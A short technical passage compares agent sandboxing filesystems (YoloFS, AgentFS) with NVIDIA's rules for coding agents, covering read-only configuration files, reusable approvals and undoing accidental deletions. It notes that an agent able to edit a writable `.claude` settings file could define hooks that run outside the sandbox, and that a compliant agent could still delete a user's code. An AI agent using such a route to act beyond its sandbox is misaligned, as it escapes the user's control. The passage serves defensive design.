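NVIDIA's rule on configuration files is stricter than what most overlays enforce. Only the user should change these files, by hand, and an agent's edit should fail even if the user approves it. A commit that includes `.claude/settings.json` would break this rule, so a commit tool should leave such files out. YoloFS can satisfy the rule with a per-path `read-only` setting. AgentFS, by contrast, leaves the user's real `.claude` folder writable by default, and the settings there can define hooks that run outside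 the sandbox.

NVIDIA also rejects permissions that the user grants once and the agent reuses. YoloFS's saved answers are such permissions, though each covers only a single path. Asking every time also has drawbacks, as the YoloFS reports showed and NVIDIA acknowledges. Redirected writes mean fewer questions, because Ana can let the agent change files freely and look at the result once.

NVIDIA would let an agent write inside the workspace without approval, except to configuration files. Its guidance leaves the user to deal with inaccurate output from AI tools. An agent could therefore comply with all nine controls and still delete Ana's source code by mistake. She could undo the deletion if a redirecting filesystem covered the project.
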